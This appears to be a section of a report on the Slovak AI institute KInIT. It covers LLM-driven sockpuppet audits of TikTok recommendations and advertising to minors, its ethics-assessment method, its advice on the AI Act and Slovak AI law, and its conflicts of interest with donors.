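The group ran its later audits under AI-Auditology, a 23-month project that began in August 2024 with money from Slovakia's recovery plan. The project covered TikTok and YouTube Shorts. KInIT's *D4.1 Audit execution and evaluation methods* (2026) describes two audits in detail, both of TikTok. Their bots no longer rely on hashtags but on a language model, GPT-4.1, which reads a video's description and, where available, a transcript to identify its topic and, if needed, which side it takes. The bot then follows a simple rule to either watch and like the video or skip it. This has to happen within seconds, because TikTok may treat a pause as a sign of interest.

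*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) used 68 such accounts that appeared to be in the United States, in September 2025 and January 2026. The accounts took one side, or in a few cases both, on vaccines, climate change, the flat-earth theory or US politics, with cooking as a neutral comparison. TikTok personalised feeds much more strongly towards cooking than towards the polarising topics, except US politics. These results broadly agree with *ClipMind* (Gong, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025), which found that TikTok showed more and more similar videos to users interested in food or beauty but found no "rabbit holes" of extreme content on war or mental health.

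On polarising topics, TikTok tended to recommend videos on the side the account had taken, which is unsurprising because most of the bots liked only those videos. In US politics, the feeds also drifted towards videos opposing the right, whereas several earlier audits had found a drift to the right. Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in the US may explain this.

The other audit concerns the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's regulation on online platforms. The DSA bans advertising to minors based on profiling, but it defines an advertisement as something a platform is paid to promote, so posts that a brand pays an influencer to make fall outside the ban. For *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) ran four pairs of TikTok accounts in Germany in December 2025. The accounts in each pair had the same interest, but one was aged 16 or 17 and the other 20 or 21.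 Each account was active for an hour a day over ten days. An AI model then sorted the commercial content, and its labels for the type of content matched those of human checkers about 90% of the time. The researchers dropped the pair interested in politics because its videos were too hard to classify.

| Account | Paid ads | On the user's topic | Other commercial posts | On the user's topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
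| Beauty, minor | 21 | 5% | 148 | 92% |
| Beauty, adult | 6 | 33% | 240 | 64% |
| Fitness, minor | 0 | – | 45 | 89% |
| Fitness, adult | 301 | 19% | 233 | 92% |
| Gaming, minor | 7 | 43% | 44 | 93% |
| Gaming, adult | 208 | 24% | 93 | 88% |

Solarova and colleagues conclude that TikTok obeys the ban but that minors still receive heavily personalised commercial content, most of it unlabelled. They want EU law to define advertising by its commercial purpose and to extend the ban accordingly. According to KInIT, the study won a best paper award at FAccT, a leading conference on fairness and accountability in computing.

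The legal gap is real, but the headline comparison is misleading. Solarova and colleagues report that profiling of minors through influencer and brand posts was five to eight times stronger than profiling of adults through paid ads, which compares different kinds of content as well as different ages. The influencer and brand posts shown to adults also closely matched their interests. A feed that has learned to show beauty videos will include beauty promotions, so the result does not prove that TikTok targets promotions in particular. The finding that TikTok complies with the ban is also tentative, because it rests on 28 paid ads shown to three accounts.

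### Can regulators rely on such audits?

The DSA requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examines the first reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The auditors mostly reviewed documents and settings and interviewed staff, and different firms tested the same rule in different ways. TikTok's auditors said they could not assess its recommendations over the whole period and reached negative conclusions. Other platforms passed despite similar gaps in the evidence. Solarova and colleagues want regulators to add sockpuppet audits, which test what a system does in practice.

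Platforms could cite KInIT's own research to argue that a single audit is weak grounds for a fine if results change with the measure or the year. Solarova and colleagues acknowledge that current audits are hard to replicate and use bots that are unlike real users. Like Mosnar and colleagues, they favour publishing the methods and repeating the audits over time.

That would be expensive with today's methods. In *Model-based Algorithmic Auditing of Social Media AI Algorithms*, Srba, Pecher and colleagues (2025) propose a general model of users, content and interactions that would help design audits and predict what a user does next. They hope that reducing manual work will make audits easier to repeat and to run on several platforms. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), by researchers elsewhere, describes agents that assess each item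 on a live platform, with simulated users based on survey data.

Repeated audits would show when a platform's behaviour changes, but not why. Comparing accounts that run at the same time, as in the advertising audit, avoids part of this problem because the accounts use the same version of the platform. Using real phones could also help, because likes and follows are missing on TikTok's website. In *How Students Help (Us) Audit Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, Pytlík, Macák and Tvaroh describe an audit of Instagram that they carried out on Android phones as secondary school students supervised by KInIT.

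Regulators would also need a sound test for a violation. Solarova and colleagues suggest, as an example, concluding that a platform profiles minors if minors do not see significantly fewer personalised ads than adults. Small audits often miss real differences, so a platform that obeyed the law could fail this test because the auditors used too few accounts. A fairer test would set the permitted level of personalisation in advance and use enough accounts to tell whether the platform exceeds it.

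## AI ethics work and advice to Slovak public bodies

KInIT's ethics and law researchers contributed to its research on platform audits and advertising to minors. Juraj Podroužek, who leads the ethics team, has a doctorate in philosophy and spent more than ten years in the technology industry. According to his profile on KInIT's website, the team runs ethical assessments of AI systems and workshops with companies.

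The team takes its definition of trustworthy AI from the EU. In 2019 the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, of which Bieliková was a member, defined it as AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. The group set seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
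- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

In 2020 the group published a checklist of more than 100 questions based on these requirements, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI).

### How the team assesses a system

Gavornik, Podroužek and colleagues (2022), in *Utilising the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, argue that the checklist is a good core for an assessment but too vague to use alone. A company that fills it in may receive the recommendation to "establish mechanisms to ensure fairness in your AI system", with no indication of how. KInIT therefore adds an analysis of the people affected, a map of the data and a table of risks. An assessment then goes roughly as follows:

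1. Participants list the groups that the system affects. Some are affected directly, because they design, use or manage it, and others only indirectly. Participants place each group on a grid according to how much it could gain or lose and how aware of this, or sensitive to it, the group is.
2. They map where the data come from and how they move through the system, and ask whether each source is reliable and its use fair. People may now object to the use of public data from the internet that they would have accepted a few years earlier.
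3. They discuss the checklist's questions to identify specific risks.
4. For each risk, they note who would suffer most, score its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, and choose a countermeasure.

Companies can reuse much of this to meet legal requirements. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires an impact assessment before high-risk processing of personal data, and the data map can supply part of that assessment. The AI Act requires a conformity assessment, which most providers carry out themselves, before a high-risk system goes on the market.

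Gavornik and colleagues base their case on their own experience with companies and research teams, including the team behind KInIT's YouTube audit. They did not compare assessments with and without the additions, so the claim that the additions lead to better systems is plausible but unproven. They also say they have not yet found a good way to involve some of the people most affected.

### The facial recognition assessment

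The paper includes part of the risk table from an assessment of a facial recognition system.

| Risk | Most affected | Likelihood | Impact | Proposed countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People cannot avoid biometric identification | People on camera, informed or not | 5 | 4 | Guidelines for the firms that install the system, such as separate entrances without it |
| People do not know why a place uses facial recognition | People on camera, and society | 4 | 4 | Telling people before they enter and explaining what to expect before they opt in |
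| Staff trust the machine over their own judgement | Operators and outside installers | 4 | 3 | Training on difficult cases and guidelines on accuracy |

The table is more specific than anything the checklist would produce, and it separates what the company can do itself from what it can only influence. It also shows that a company may have to do little as a result of such an assessment, since none of the three countermeasures changes the software. The assessment gave forced recognition the highest possible score for likelihood, but the proposed response was a guideline that installers could ignore.

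Gavornik and colleagues do not name the product, list the participants or say whether the company adopted the countermeasures. The product may have been from Innovatrics, which sells facial recognition and was one of the first two companies whose products KInIT assessed.

They warn of two ways companies can misuse ethical assessments. In "ethics shopping", a company picks the principles that require the least change. In "bluewashing", it makes superficial changes or unsupported claims to look ethical. They recommend outside facilitators as a partial safeguard. This safeguard is weaker if the company being assessed also helps fund and govern the facilitator, as Innovatrics does with KInIT.

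### CERAI and the AI Act

Slovakia's investments ministry (MIRRI) set up the Permanent Commission on Ethics and Regulation in Artificial Intelligence (CERAI) as an independent advisory body. In *Východiská a zameranie Stálej komisie pre etiku a reguláciu umelej inteligencie*, a statement of aims approved on 25 May 2021, CERAI's members committed to issuing opinions, helping prepare legislation and raising awareness of AI ethics.

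Podroužek is a former member, though his profile does not give the dates. The commission has also included Martin Takáč, who teaches cognitive science at Comenius University, according to his profile on the website of the Slovak conference ITAPA (*Martin Takáč*). A copy of the ministry's list of experts, kept by the media-monitoring company Monitora (2022), names another member, Erich Šašinka of EEA, which develops AI for medicine and education.

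On 29 March 2022, CERAI (2022) issued an opinion on the draft AI Act that was stricter than the draft in several respects. It proposed that:

- police should face the same restrictions whether they identify people live or from recordings
- biometric identification in semi-public spaces, meaning places with controlled entry, should count as high-risk
- systems that generate deepfakes should also count as high-risk
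- anyone using AI to write text that appears human should have to disclose it

The commission also supported a change, already in the draft by then, that extended the ban on social scoring from public authorities to everyone.

The Act the EU passed in 2024 bans social scoring by companies as well as by the state. It still has stricter rules for live identification than for later identification, and it does not class deepfake generators as high-risk. AI-written text must be disclosed only when it informs the public on matters of public interest, and not if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. CERAI was one of many bodies that commented on the draft, so where the final text matches its opinion, this is weak evidence that CERAI influenced it.

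KInIT's Gavornik and colleagues, including Bieliková, wrote that ethical risk assessment should be a binding part of the AI Act's conformity assessment. They cited a position paper on the draft Act that Bieliková and three colleagues had published the same year. The final Act did not go that far, but it does require public bodies, and some private ones, to assess how certain high-risk systems would affect fundamental rights before using them.

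In another 2022 article, *Reconsidering the regulation of facial recognition in public spaces*, Solarova, Podroužek and colleagues argued that a general ban was not the only solution. They wanted the law to reflect the risks of each use and to distinguish open public spaces from semi-public ones such as office buildings. CERAI's opinion contains a similar distinction. Podroužek may have proposed it to the commission, but the opinion does not record who did.

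### Slovakia's law to apply the AI Act

Member states must decide which authorities will enforce the AI Act, and Slovakia has changed its plans. An earlier draft law gave MIRRI the main responsibility and was meant to take effect on 1 January 2026, according to the *AI Legislative Guide* from Lex Mundi, a network of law firms. A draft from early 2026 named a new Office for Digital Integrity as the supervisor instead.

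The ministry also planned rules for the state's own use of AI. MIRRI's *Strategický prístup k AI v podmienkach Slovenskej republiky* (2026), a set of slides for a workshop on 27 February, lists a compulsory fundamental rights assessment for every public-sector system that affects citizens. Public bodies would have to enter their systems in a central register before using them, and a person would make the final decision in critical cases. A new ethics board at the ministry would oversee the ethical use of AI. The state wants AI to support 20 important decision-making processes, so the assessments could be important. They resemble what KInIT's researchers asked for in 2022, but the AI Act already contained similar ideas, and the slides contain no reference to the institute.

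Slovakia's ombudsman (Verejný ochranca práv) objected that the country's draft AI law left gaps in the protection of rights (*Pripomienky verejného ochrancu práv k návrhu zákona o umelej inteligencii*, 2026). In November 2024, Slovakia had named the ombudsman and the data protection office as the bodies that protect fundamental rights under the EU AI Act, without telling the ombudsman beforehand. The Act allows such bodies to request documents on high-risk systems and, in justified cases, to have the systems tested. But the ombudsman's legal powers cover public authorities but not private companies, courts or prosecutors, and many high-risk systems are in banking, insurance and criminal justice.

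The ombudsman asked the government to consider involving other bodies, such as the national human rights centre, and to fund and staff the new work. The draft also had no procedure for cases where the new supervisor itself violated someone's rights. If the gap for private companies remains, voluntary assessments like KInIT's will matter more there, although they give the people affected no right to complain.

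On 29 June 2026, EU member states gave final approval to a package that simplifies and relaxes EU law on AI, according to Noviny.sk's *EÚ schválila pravidlá pre umelú inteligenciu, vyzliekacie aplikácie končia* (2026).

In August, the Slovak bill was on its way to the Legislative Council, which reviews bills for the government, according to Teraz.sk's *MIRRI* (2026). By 26 August, the plan was for the investments ministry to coordinate supervision and for the law to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Teraz.sk's *Vláda* (2026). This looks like a return to the earlier arrangement, though other offices could do much of the supervising. It is unclear whether parliament has passed the bill or whether the bill contains any proposal from KInIT.

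### Advice through Hopero

KInIT's best-documented advice to a public body is its 2025 work for the Council for Media Services, the Slovak regulator that enforces the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). The Council had drafted a method for assessing the "severity" of online platforms, to help it decide which to supervise first. KInIT compared the method with good practice under similar regulations, recommended changes and discussed them with the Council. It also held three full-day workshops for Council members and staff on the DSA, AI regulation and how EU digital rules overlap. KInIT has not reported whether the Council changed its method.

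The work was part of Hopero, the EU-backed advice centre. In 2025 Hopero also introduced AI to the education ministry, the cities of Bratislava and Nitra, the State Geological Institute of Dionýz Štúr and the health insurer Všeobecná zdravotná poisťovňa. KInIT gives no details of these projects, so it is unclear whether they led to a working system or only to a first consultation. Hopero trained 86 people that year, from companies and public bodies.

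KInIT also built the AI Maturity Assessment, a tool for Hopero. Organisations use it to assess themselves in five areas: strategy, focus, talent, AI ethics and infrastructure. Of the 95 assessments, 88% came from small and medium-sized firms, 9% from the public sector and 3% from large companies. More than 60% of the organisations had invested in AI or were doing so. Strategy and focus were much more developed than ethics and infrastructure.

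These figures describe only the organisations that used the tool, which probably already had some interest in AI, so the 60% is likely too high for Slovakia as a whole. KInIT's finding that the public sector is at an early stage is based on eight or nine responses, and only three large companies responded. Organisations also scored themselves, and a low score for ethics could partly reflect harder questions in that area.

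In 2025 KInIT, Hopero and CERAI also ran the AI Awards for companies that develop or use AI responsibly. TrollWall AI, which makes tools for detecting harmful online content, won. KInIT's current policy research includes ALFIE, a project to make AI development easier and more ethical. According to KInIT's *ALFIE*, the institute studies how well existing ethical principles work in practice. In EUDHIT, which began in 2025, KInIT and its partners are preparing policy plans and indicators for technology that serves people and democracy.

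### Conflicts of interest

KInIT advises on AI rules, and companies that sell AI products help fund it and sit on its board. In her introduction to the 2025 report, Bieliková credits donations with increasing the institute's impact on society, including by "taking part in AI discourse in society". KInIT's experts appeared in Slovak media 159 times that year.

Innovatrics has the most obvious interest, because the AI Act regulates biometrics closely. The case against a general ban on facial recognition suits a company that sells it. But binding ethical assessments would probably increase its costs, as would CERAI's proposal on semi-public spaces, which resembles the distinction in KInIT's article. KInIT's positions therefore do not consistently favour its donors, and many people with no stake in biometrics also oppose a general ban. Donors could still influence which subjects the researchers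 choose or how strongly they word their conclusions.

KInIT also has its own interests in this work. It runs ethical assessments and recommends outside facilitators, so a law making assessments compulsory could bring it more work. It advises the media regulator on which platforms to supervise first, and its researchers want regulators to use the kind of audit that KInIT carries out. It has advised the education ministry through Hopero and expects the ministry to co-finance lorAI.

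These overlaps are hard to avoid in a small country with few AI specialists, but KInIT could disclose them more clearly. In their 2022 paper, Gavornik and colleagues acknowledge partial support from an EU project but do not mention the institute's company donors, its main source of income at the time. A reader of the facial recognition example would not learn that one of those donors sells such systems. KInIT could state this in every paper and policy submission on biometrics, and make similar disclosures when its work affects other donors' products.
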